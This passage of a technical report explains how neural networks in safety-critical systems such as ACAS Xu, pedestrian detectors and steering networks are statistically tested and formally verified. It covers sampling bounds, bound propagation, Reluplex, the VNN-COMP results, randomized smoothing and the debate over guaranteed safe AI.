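The calculation also assumes that the inputs follow the operational profile. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure an accuracy of 94%, and one with 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86%. In Germany, where there are roughly four cats to every three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%. Either tester could have calculated this figure by weighting the results for cats and dogs by that ratio, if they knew it.

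For a railway or a road, the profile contains far more than two categories. Wiesbrock proposes a structured description of the ODD with a probability for each feature and rules for how features depend on one another, such as summer being warmer than winter. Software then calculates the probabilities of whole situations and draws test cases from them. Wiesbrock demonstrates the modelling on automatic trains. The method makes the assumed profile explicit, so others can criticise it. Somebody still has to supply the probabilities, and those of rare and dangerous combinations are probably the hardest to estimate.

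### Bounding the Black Box

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose using this kind of sampling to certify networks. A regulator sets an acceptable failure probability and a range of disturbances, such as glare or sensor noise. The developer then tests whether the network's failure probability stays within that limit, without access to its weights.

For one image, a tool called RoMA generates random disturbances within the range and records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer under each disturbance. It then tests whether these scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. If they don't, it transforms the scores and tests again. It uses the fitted curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would exceed a set confidence. A second tool, gRoMA, repeats this for many images of one category, such as pedestrians, averages the results, and adds a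 margin for sampling error.

Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with an emergency braking system and a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, but they report no measurements. The sampling margin alone makes this limit impractical to demonstrate. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which states that the average of n independent values between 0 and 1 falls short of the true average by more than t with a probability of at most e^(−2nt²). A margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take a computer about 73,000 years to process at a million images a second. The exact binomial bound still requires 4.6 billion tests without a failure. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's bound is conservative and say that developers can calculate n in advance, but they don't give the number. A margin of one percentage point is practical because it requires only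 about 23,000 images.

The assumption of a normal distribution is a second weakness. A probability of 10⁻⁹ lies about six standard deviations from the mean, where a sample of ordinary size contains no data, so the estimate depends entirely on the assumed shape. Levy and Perl cite agreement within 1% of exact calculations on the small ACAS Xu networks. In a test of a language model on text with typing errors, the tool estimated a robustness of 94.44%, and the true figure was 94.61%. That is very accurate for a robustness score, but the error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as 10⁻⁹.

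The procedure also starts only from images that the network classifies correctly, so it leaves out any pedestrian the network misses in perfect conditions. It measures a probability per disturbed image, which someone has to convert to compare it with the hourly limit. Levy and Perl warn that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and that the certificate doesn't cover conditions outside the agreed range. They sensibly separate the regulator's decision from the developer's measurement, an approach that would work equally well with the binomial bound.

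### Searching for failures in simulation

Many dangerous situations are too rare or too risky to test on a real road or in real airspace. Testers therefore describe a scenario with numbers, such as the speeds of two aircraft and the angle at which they meet, and run it in a simulator. If they draw these numbers from the operational profile, they can estimate a failure rate as before. The comparison of the ACAS Xu networks with their score table used this method. The networks had 21 fewer near mid-air collisions than the table, but counts of this size vary by about 38 through chance alone, so the difference is no evidence that the networks are safer.

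A random search finds one near mid-air collision in about 6,900 encounters when the networks are in control. A directed search needs a score for how close each run came to failure, such as the smallest distance between the aircraft. An optimisation algorithm changes the scenario, keeps the changes that reduce the distance, and repeats. Adaptive stress testing also accounts for how probable the disturbances are, so it favours failures that could plausibly occur.

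The number of failures found by a directed search is not a failure rate, because the algorithm selects for bad cases. Testers who only want to see more of the dangerous encounters can simulate them 100 times as often as they occur and count each failure in them as one hundredth of a failure. This preserves the estimate of the failure rate, but testers have to know in advance which encounters are dangerous. When a directed search finds no failures, the result is difficult to interpret, because the algorithm may have searched the wrong cases.

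The simulator may also be wrong. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop held by the US National Science Foundation, notes that testing and simulation can lack relevance to real deployment. If a simulator makes one situation in 10,000 look harmless when it isn't, the network could fail in all of those situations without any failure in simulation. No number of simulated runs can then support a claimed failure rate below 1 in 10,000. Testers can look for such errors by comparing simulated with real data, but they need real examples of the rare situations. This is why the months of flight trials that led to changes in the alert logic of ACAS X were valuable.

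### The claim that a passed campaign supports

If a pedestrian detector passes 10,000 independent tests, and the operational profile is correct and the labels are reliable, its makers can claim with 99% confidence that this version misses fewer than 1 in 2,170 of the pedestrians it will meet under that profile. The claim doesn't cover a retrained version or a city with different streets and weather. It also doesn't give an accident rate for the car, which may brake in time even if the detector misses a pedestrian in one frame, and may still crash when the detector is right.

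Testers also can't assume that the remaining failures are spread evenly. If 1 pedestrian in 5,000 uses a wheelchair, a network that misses every wheelchair user still has a 13.5% chance of passing all 10,000 tests. Testers who think of this group in advance can sample it separately, and 459 passes in a row would put its miss rate below 1% with 99% confidence.

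## How a property of a neural network is proved

A proof covers every input in a given set, including small groups that a random sample could miss, but engineers first have to describe that set in numbers.

A verification problem has a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. The verifier has to show that f(x) lies in Y for every x in X, or find an x in X for which it does not. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe X and Y as a precondition and a postcondition, which are also the two parts of an Airbus contract for a C function.

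The third of the ten ACAS Xu properties is typical. X contains encounters in which the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and flying almost directly towards the ownship, with both aircraft near their top speeds. Y contains the outputs in which "clear of conflict" does not have the best score. Local robustness is another common kind of property. For it, X contains every input that differs from a chosen one by at most δ in any coordinate, and Y contains the outputs that give the same answer as the chosen input.

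Most verifiers look for a counterexample. They combine the limits on x, the equations of the network and the statement that the output is unacceptable, and check whether all of these can hold at once. If they can't, the property is true.

### Bounding the output

The main techniques can be shown on a network with one input and two neurons:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

For any x, at least one neuron returns 0 and y is the absolute value of x, so the network computes the same thing as the height function from the first section. Suppose we want to prove that y is at most 1 whenever x is between −1 and 1. This is obviously true, but a verifier needs a method that also works on networks with hundreds of neurons.

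Bound propagation calculates limits on a network's outputs, layer by layer, for a given set of inputs. The simplest version uses intervals. To find the upper limit of a neuron's total, the verifier takes the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight. It does the reverse for the lower limit. For example, a neuron might have a bias of 1, a first input between 4 and 6 with weight 0.5, and a second input between 1 and 3 with weight −2. Its total is at most 0.5 × 6 − 2 × 1 + 1 = 2 and at least 0.5 × 4 − 2 × 3 + 1 = −3, so its output after the ReLU lies between 0 and 2.

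In the two-neuron network, both totals lie between −1 and 1, so each neuron outputs a value between 0 and 1, and the upper limit on y is 2. This limit neither proves nor refutes the claim. For y to reach 2, x would have to be 1 for one neuron and −1 for the other. Both neurons receive the same x, but the interval calculation doesn't take this into account.

Linear relaxation keeps that record by bounding each neuron with straight lines. Suppose a neuron's total z lies between l and u. If l is positive, the ReLU changes nothing, and if u is negative, the neuron always returns 0. Only an unstable neuron, for which l is negative and u is positive, needs an approximation. Its graph lies below the line that joins its two ends, and above any line through zero with a slope α between 0 and 1:

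αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper lines for the two neurons are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds them, x cancels and the sum is 1, which proves the claim.

CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, combines the lines layer by layer until it has an upper and a lower limit on the output, both linear functions of the input. When each input has its own range, the largest value of a linear function is easy to find by setting each input to one end of its range.

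The slope α matters when a later layer subtracts a neuron's output. Take the network y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), which returns 0 for negative x, follows x up to 0.5 and then stays at 0.5, like a limiter on a steering command. The claim is that y never exceeds 0.5 when x is between −1 and 1. Intervals give a limit of 1. Linear relaxation gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(x − 0.5).

The largest value of the right-hand side is 1 if α is 0, 1.5 if α is 1, and 0.75 if α is 0.5. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for good slopes through repeated small improvements, much as training adjusts weights. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor search can only make the bound weaker. Here no slope gives a bound below 0.75, so the claim remains undecided.

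### Splitting the problem

The verifier can prove the claim about the limiter by splitting the range of x at 0. Between −1 and 0, both neurons return 0, so y is 0. Between 0 and 1, the first neuron returns x, and a lower bound with slope 1 shows that the second returns at least x − 0.5, so y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The two halves cover the whole range, so the claim is true. In the earlier network, even interval bounds are enough after the same split, because one of the two neurons returns 0 throughout each half.

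Branch and bound applies this idea repeatedly. The verifier computes bounds for a region and discards the region if they prove the property. Otherwise it searches the region for a counterexample and, if it finds none, splits the region and repeats the process on each part. This is sound because a region contains a counterexample exactly when at least one of its parts does (Gokavarapu, 2025, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*).

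Splitting doesn't make up for every weak bound. If a verifier used only intervals on the limiter, it would compute an upper bound of 0.5 + w for any piece of width w above 0.5. This bound is too high however thin the piece is, so the verifier would keep splitting forever.

Splitting the inputs works well when there are few of them. Halving the range of each of the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network produces 32 regions. A colour image of 84 by 28 pixels consists of 7,056 numbers, and halving the range of each would produce 2⁷⁰⁵⁶ regions. For larger networks, verifiers usually split on neurons instead, considering one case where an unstable neuron's total is at least 0 and another where it is at most 0. Each case removes one bend, and once no unstable neurons remain, the problem is linear and the verifier can solve it exactly. The assumption about the neuron also restricts which inputs are possible,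 which the β-CROWN method uses to tighten the bounds.

Another option is to define X with few dimensions, even though the network has many inputs. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, did this for networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. They rendered the same view in clear weather and in fog and blended the two images with a strength s between 0 and 1. The verifier then had one unknown instead of thousands of pixels. Using CROWN and splitting the range of s, they calculated bounds on how far the steering could drift at any strength, for networks with 5,152 to 101,888 ReLU neurons. They preferred wide networks to deep ones because, with the same number of neurons, greater depth made the bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide. Their proofs cover blended images, which may differ from what a camera would record in moderate fog.

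### Describing the network exactly

Some methods start from an exact description of the network. If it were known which neurons were active, meaning that they pass their total on unchanged, the problem would reduce to linear equations and inequalities. The simplex method, a standard algorithm, can efficiently decide whether these have a common solution. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) attributes the difficulty to the fact that each neuron can be either active or inactive. Two neurons allow four combinations, and 300 neurons allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

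Reluplex extends the simplex method so that it doesn't have to make all these choices in advance. It lets a neuron's output be temporarily inconsistent with its total, then repairs the inconsistency. Katz and colleagues illustrate it with equations for the first two-neuron network above, asking whether some x between 0 and 1 makes y at least 0.5.

1. All values start at 0, which makes y too small, so the algorithm raises y to 0.5. To keep the sum correct, it also raises the first neuron's output to 0.5.
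2. The first neuron's total is still 0, which is inconsistent with an output of 0.5. The algorithm raises the total to 0.5.
3. That total equals x, so x becomes 0.5. The second neuron's total becomes −0.5, which is consistent with its output of 0.

Every constraint now holds, so x = 0.5 is a solution, found without any splitting. On larger problems, Reluplex splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times. It also tightens the bounds as it goes, and Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest. If Reluplex reaches a contradiction after eight nested splits and the fifth caused it, Reluplex undoes the last three immediately.

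Mixed-integer programming handles the choice with a variable b that must be 0 or 1. For a neuron with total z between l and u, and output y, the constraints are:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ub, y ≤ z − l(1 − b)

The constraints force y to equal z if b is 1 and 0 if b is 0. A solver usually starts by allowing fractional values of b, then uses branch and bound to make them whole. When fractions are allowed, y can be as large as u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper line of the linear relaxation.

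Tight limits l and u therefore matter here too. When z is 0, limits of −1 and 1 allow y to reach only 0.5, while limits of −1,000 and 1,000 allow it to reach 500. Katz and colleagues used a single very large constant when they tried Gurobi, a commercial solver, which may partly explain its poor results. On eight simple queries about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours, Gurobi solved three and timed out whenever it had to split. Four general-purpose logic solvers solved at most two each, and Reluplex solved all eight.

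### Why some cases remain hard

Katz and colleagues also showed that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. This problem is in NP because checking a counterexample only requires running the network on it. NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case of an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, and such an algorithm could be used to solve every other problem in NP efficiently.

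The proof translates a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not c" becomes 1 − c. If the three terms of a clause have the values p, q and r, the expression

1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r)

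is 1 when at least one term is true and 0 when none is. A network that computes this for each of n clauses and adds the results can output n only if some choice satisfies the whole formula. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore be a fast solver for 3-SAT.

The translation must also prevent inputs from being fractions. The expression that Katz and colleagues published for this purpose allows 0.5. This can be fixed by requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be zero for each input x, because on the interval from 0 to 1 that expression is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1.

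NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many real queries are much easier. The difficulty depends partly on how a network computes its function. The tool Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it gives the same outputs but has more unstable neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove.

### The ACAS Xu proofs

Before Reluplex, dedicated tools could handle only networks with perhaps 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Each ACAS Xu prototype network has 300 hidden neurons in six layers. The table gives the results Katz and colleagues reported in 2017, with total times converted to averages per network.

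| Property | Result | Average time per network |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Proved on 41 networks, undecided on 4 | 2.7 hours (proved cases) |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Counterexample on 35, proved on 1 | 39 minutes (counterexamples) |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | Proved on 42 | 11 minutes |
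| 4. Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly than the ownship: not "clear of conflict" | Proved on 42 | 5 minutes |
| 5. Near intruder approaching from the left: "strong right" | Proved on 1 | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | Proved on 1 | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Undecided on 1 | Timed out |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample on 1 | 11 hours |
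| 9. Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | Proved on 1 | 28 hours |
| 10. Distant intruder: "clear of conflict" | Proved on 1 | 5.5 hours |

Property 3 took minutes and property 7 timed out, even though all these networks are the same size. The two properties cover very different sets of inputs. Property 7 covers every distance up to 60,760 feet, every direction and heading, and the full range of speeds. The set for property 3 has about one forty-millionth of that volume. The claim that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead is therefore proved only for this small set.

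Robustness checks can take much longer as the allowed input change grows. Around one test point, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that no change of up to 0.01 in the inputs alters the advisory, 22 minutes for changes of up to 0.05, and four hours for changes of up to 0.1. Around another point, it proved robustness for changes of up to 0.025 but found a counterexample for 0.05. Proving global robustness, which applies to all inputs at once, requires the verifier to compare two copies of the network, and Katz and colleagues managed it only for small networks.

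Researchers still use these networks and properties to compare verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 186 checks, which test the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. A tool gets no points for a check it doesn't finish within 116 seconds.

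The best tools in the competition have largely converged on combining linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the methods described above, and for smaller networks it can pass tight bounds to a mixed-integer solver. The runner-up, NeuralSAT, is closer to Reluplex. It records combinations of active and inactive neurons that led to a contradiction, to avoid them later, and uses bounds to detect new contradictions. PyRAT and CORA, which came next, propagate zonotopes. These are sets that express several values in terms of shared unknowns, which preserves some of the relationships between values that intervals lose.

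MathWorks also presents the benchmark as a worked example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, for a 2026 release of its commercial software. For property 6, MathWorks configures α,β-CROWN to split the set of inputs and compute α-CROWN bounds for each piece. The configuration also includes a search for counterexamples, with up to 10,000 restarts, that moves an input step by step in the direction that brings the property closest to failing.

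### What each answer allows an engineer to claim

If a sound verifier proves the property, the network with these weights satisfies it for every input in X. Unlike the result of a random test campaign, this conclusion requires no confidence level or operational profile. The proof does not cover inputs outside X or rounding on the aircraft's processor.

Some verifiers can produce a certificate so that others don't have to trust the tool. For the first two-neuron network, the certificate could be an instruction to add the two upper lines, which gives y ≤ 1. Gokavarapu describes certificates of this kind. They list the multipliers for combining the inequalities, and a small program can check them with exact arithmetic. But every region the verifier discards needs its own certificate, and Reluplex made 1.5 million splits to prove property 1 on 41 networks.

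A counterexample is easier to trust than a proof because an engineer can run the network on it. If the output is unacceptable, the property is false, even if the verifier has bugs. When tools disagree in the competition, the organisers accept a claimed counterexample only if it breaks the property when they run the network on it. In 2025, some counterexamples broke the property on one machine but not on another, because of rounding.

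The engineer still has to work out how much a counterexample matters. Katz and colleagues planned to retrain the network that failed property 8 but accepted the failures of property 2. X may also contain combinations of inputs that never occur in flight, and one counterexample doesn't show how common inputs that violate the property are. Other methods can help by working backwards from the unacceptable outputs to the inputs that produce them, or by calculating the proportion of X that satisfies the property. The proportion that violates it is a failure probability only if every input in X is equally likely.

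If the verifier reaches no decision, the engineer can't claim that the property is true or that it is false. The four undecided networks for property 1 may satisfy it, but the 41 proofs for other networks are no evidence that they do. A long search that finds no counterexample counts as testing but isn't a proof.

An undecided run can still prove a weaker claim. In the limiter example, the engineer can't yet claim that y is at most 0.5 but can claim that it is at most 0.75, which the steering may tolerate. In branch and bound, the verifier has also proved the property for every region it has discarded. The engineer can give the verifier more time for the remaining regions or restrict the claim to a smaller X. The engineer can also retrain the network to keep its bounds tight, but the new network needs its own proof.

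## Limits of size and of specification

Reluplex took 2.7 hours on average for each proof of property 1 on the ACAS Xu networks, and it never settled property 7. Verifiers have improved a lot since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu checks within the limit of 116 seconds each. The winner, α,β-CROWN, finished many of these checks in about two seconds, although it ran on a graphics processor, which the Reluplex team did not have. The networks in cars and robots are far larger, and most process images, for which the right output is much harder to specify.

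### What verifiers settled in 2026

In the main part of the 2026 competition, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 checks (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Nearly a third of the checks concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters (weights and biases). Excluding those checks, it settled 91%. The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per check | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
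|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers with weights of ±1 | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers, 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifier, 200 categories | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 min (average) | 18 | 0 | 0 |

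The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is about 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN proved every property of it. But there were only 18 checks, and some let only one pixel change. In the transformer checks, every pixel can change by one brightness level out of 255. Transformers also multiply pairs of values that both depend on the input, and linear bounds are looser for a product than for a ReLU. The traffic sign networks replace the ReLU with a function that jumps between −1 and 1, so a tiny change in an early layer can grow into a large one. The best of them recognises 96% of German signs, but no tool proved any property of these networks.

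These shares don't measure the proportion of ordinary images a verifier can handle, because the designers of several benchmarks removed the images that plain CROWN could verify. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained six image classifiers with a method that keeps their bounds tight, and ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. One network sorted small photographs into ten categories with 83.5% accuracy. For 66.0% of the images, the verifier proved that the network's answer stayed correct under any change of up to two brightness levels per pixel. It reached no decision on 6.6%. A wider network was more accurate, at 85.4%, but the verifier proved this for 60.3% of the images and left 14.3% undecided. For changes of up to eight levels, the better of two networks had a proved accuracy of 35.5% and an ordinary accuracy of 57.2%. Networks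 trained purely for accuracy exceed 95% on the same photographs, so developers currently have to accept many more mistakes to get networks with provable answers.

Progress from year to year is also hard to measure. The best tool settled 2,575 checks in 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, but the main part of the competition then had 16 benchmarks and now has 24. Both reports suggest adding benchmarks designed for such comparisons.

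A high score doesn't show that a tool is sound. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer checks, 77 more than the winner. That benchmark excluded nearly all images with known counterexamples, so a false claim of proof would probably go undetected. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. SobolBox, whose developer describes its proofs as "high-confidence but unsound", got full marks on two benchmarks. Another benchmark includes deliberately hard-to-find counterexamples to catch false claims of proof. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers on it, and α,β-CROWN gave one.

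### A few thousand neurons or a hundred thousand

Levy and Perl write that exact verification is intractable for networks with more than a few thousand neurons, because the problem is NP-complete. In the same year, Ghalan and colleagues calculated bounds for a steering network with 101,888 ReLU neurons. The two findings are compatible because exact verification and calculating bounds are different tasks.

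An exact method has to decide every case, and the number of cases can double with each unstable neuron. Ghalan and colleagues needed only an upper bound on the steering error, and a bound somewhat above the true maximum was still useful. They also varied only the strength of the fog or darkness, which kept the set of inputs very narrow.

A rough calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose a neuron in the first layer receives 7,056 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and each value can change by up to 2/255. If the values change independently, their effects can all add up, and the neuron's total can move by as much as 7,056 × 0.01 × 2/255, or about 0.55. If the values change together along one fixed direction, and the signs of the changes are unrelated to the signs of the weights, the effects largely cancel. The total then typically moves by about √7,056 × 0.01 × 2/255, or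 0.0066, which is 1/84 as much. As a result, far fewer neurons are unstable, and the bounds stay tight through later layers.

Levy and Perl's figure of "a few thousand neurons" is too low a limit, even for exact methods. NP-completeness sets no limit on the number of neurons, and α,β-CROWN, which is exact on ReLU networks given enough time, settled 160 of 200 checks on image classifiers with millions of parameters. The figure better fits the harder problem of computing the exact proportion of inputs that violate a property. Levy and Perl report that an exact count took hours on the 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks and timed out after 24 hours on slightly larger ones.

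### Substitutes for proving a large network

Engineers who can't verify a large network (the teacher) can train a smaller one (the student) to imitate it, a method called distillation. They then verify the student and install it in place of the teacher. Ghalan and colleagues produced their steering networks this way. Their smallest student had 5,152 ReLU neurons, compared with about 107,000 in the teacher. On a more demanding road, however, the student needed a larger image to drive well and ended up almost as large as the teacher.

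A proof about the student doesn't apply to the teacher, and the teacher's test results don't apply to the student, which may have lost some rare but important behaviour. The specification language introduced for the 2026 competition can express properties of two networks at once, so an engineer could specify that the student's and teacher's outputs never differ by more than a given amount. But proving this would require the verifier to handle the teacher, which distillation was meant to avoid.

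Another option is to verify only the last few layers, which turn the features extracted by a large network into a decision. The competition's sentence classifiers work this way, including one that decides whether a user is asking a chatbot if it is human. A large language model converts the sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden neurons classifies them. To build a specification, the designers rewrote a sentence in many ways without changing its meaning, converted all the versions into numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. The verifier had to prove that every point in the box gets the same, correct answer. It succeeded for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662.

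A counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not correspond to any sentence, and a proof doesn't cover a new wording that the language model places outside the box. Verifying a pedestrian detector only from its features onwards would have the same limits, because it would leave out the layers that turn an image into features.

Randomized smoothing takes a different approach and works on networks of any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set out its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). They add random noise to an image many times, run the network on each copy and take the most common answer. The noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. Let p be the probability that the network gives the winning answer on a noisy copy. If p is above one half, the winner stays the same for every change to the image smaller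 than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability p. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixel values. The formula holds because the noisy copies of two similar images overlap. When the image moves by a distance r, the probability of the winning answer can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which is above one half as long as r is less than R.

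Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so it has to be estimated by testing. Suppose σ is 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the network gives the same answer on 1,000 noisy copies. By the binomial bound, p is then at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence, which makes R about 0.62. If the network gives the same answer on 100,000 copies, R rises only to 0.95. For an image of 7,056 values, a radius of 0.62 allows every value to change by just under two brightness levels, or one value to change by more than half the scale.

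The certificate covers every change within the radius, including one chosen by an attacker, whereas the tools that Levy and Perl describe estimate how often random disturbances cause errors. With smoothing, however, about one certificate in 1,000 may be wrong at this confidence level. The certificates also apply to the vote, not to the original network, so the car has to run the network many times on each image. Even then, a finite vote can occasionally pick the wrong winner. The noise also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of the images at a radius of 0.5.

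### Defining a pedestrian in pixels

Faster verifiers would not solve the problem of specification. Engineers can often write a sensible requirement for a network whose inputs are physical quantities. For example, the aerospace company Collins supplied the competition with networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts from sensor readings. One kind of requirement for these networks is that the estimate must move in the expected direction when certain readings change. Several tools settled all 62 checks.

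No known condition on pixel values separates all images that contain a pedestrian from all other images. Pedestrians can be seated, half hidden behind a van or in costume. If someone had such a condition, they could program it directly instead of training a network. *Science of Safe AI* lists these semantic properties, which have no analytical form, among the properties that formal verification often cannot handle.

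Most proofs about images avoid the problem of specification by showing local robustness around a photograph that a person has labelled. These proofs don't cover pedestrians who don't resemble anyone in the photographs. Ghalan and colleagues point out that a set of changes large enough to include the same scene at night also includes vast numbers of images that no camera could produce, and a counterexample among those means little.

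Varying a physical quantity is more realistic. In the MetaRoom benchmark, the camera moves or turns in front of an object in a room. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 properties and found counterexamples to six. But the movements are tiny, for example 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. The benchmark also gives each pixel its own range, so the verifier must consider combinations of pixel values that no single camera position would produce.

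For effects such as fog, someone has to supply the formula that changes the image. Ghalan and colleagues tried a standard physical model of fog that reproduced their simulator's images fairly well, but dropped it because the steering network reacted to it far more strongly than to the simulator's own fog. An image that looks right to a person can still be a poor substitute for predicting how a network will behave.

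A generative network can also serve as the specification. In one benchmark, the generator draws the view from a car with another vehicle ahead, given the distance to that vehicle and four numbers that vary the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier checks that the estimate is close to the distance given to the generator. This defines "a vehicle 20 metres ahead" mathematically as any image the generator draws for that distance. The benchmark has 21 properties, of which α,β-CROWN proved eight and found counterexamples to 12. The proofs cover real vehicles only to the extent that the generator can draw them, and its developers have to test that against real photographs.

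### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes a more ambitious proposal, which is to state the requirement in terms of the world instead of the image. This approach, called guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. For example, "the car never touches a pedestrian" becomes a statement about positions and speeds, which is easy to write down. A verifier then produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. This evidence could cover situations nobody has tested, and a regulator wouldn't have to trust the developer's choice of tests.

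Small examples of this already exist. In one competition benchmark, the verifier has to show that a controller is stable for a drone moving in a vertical plane. A small neural network trained to approximate the equations of flight represents the drone's motion. Two tools settled all 80 checks, with 68 proofs. Another benchmark has nine control tasks with two to six state variables, and each check covers all the states within stated limits for one task. These proofs are about the system's behaviour over time, and they depend on how accurately the equations or networks describe the motion. For example, a proof doesn't cover gusts of wind if the model omits them.

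Critics doubt that the approach can be extended outside the laboratory. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has accurate enough models of the physical or biological processes involved in the most serious threats. Even with perfect equations, someone would have to measure the initial state of the world in enough detail. Machines also wear out and people tamper with them, so a guarantee about a physical device, unlike a mathematical proof, needs repeated inspection.

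Supporters reply that a world model can be incomplete. It can allow for a range of behaviours, as when Julian and Kochenderfer limit how aircraft accelerate and turn without predicting their exact path. It can also be restricted to a narrow task. Dalrymple and colleagues allow guarantees to vary in strength, and accept probabilities where certainty is unattainable. Engineers already rely on such models, as when Airbus calculates running times from a model of a processor.

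This answers the objection fairly well for a drone controller or an aircraft advisory, but much less well for a car that detects pedestrians with a camera. The world model would have to describe how a person in a raincoat at dusk turns into pixels, so the gap left by the missing definition of a pedestrian moves from the specification to the world model. Engineers can replace the camera and detector with a statistical model of their errors, but they have to obtain that error model by testing.

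Another common objection is cost, but the evidence on it has changed. The runner-up in the 2026 competition, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 checks in the main part with no recorded errors. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. If AI can write good verifiers this quickly, it may also help with world models and specifications, as supporters of guaranteed safe AI hope. The competition's organisers eventually want to require a checkable certificate with every proof, which would remove the need to trust the AI's work on the proofs. But a certificate cannot show that the world model is accurate, and producing proofs faster does not supply the new measurements needed to check it.

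### Language models and the robots they control

Some robots now use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. OpenVLA, an open model released in 2024, has 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as VGG-16. Ladner and colleagues describe no networks of this kind. These models are difficult to verify because of their size and also because an instruction such as "clear the table", like the term "pedestrian", has no mathematical definition.

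Researchers have obtained results for language models on small examples. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether the output stays the same when the numbers that represent the words change slightly. It covers BERT-tiny, a sentence classifier with 4.4 million parameters, and the choice of the next word in GPT-2, which has 124 million. The changes are around 0.002, far too small to turn one word into another.

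These certificates are also not proofs in the sense used for ACAS Xu. The method relies on a safety multiplier, and random sampling and deliberate attacks test whether it is large enough. Raising the multiplier from 1.5 to 2 removed the wrong certificates, but lowered the success rate at one size of change from 54% to 40%. The test used 150 different texts. Even if all of them had received certificates, finding no errors would show only that fewer than about 3% of certificates are wrong, with 99% confidence. The true assurance is weaker, because the same texts were also used to find that the smaller multiplier was inadequate.

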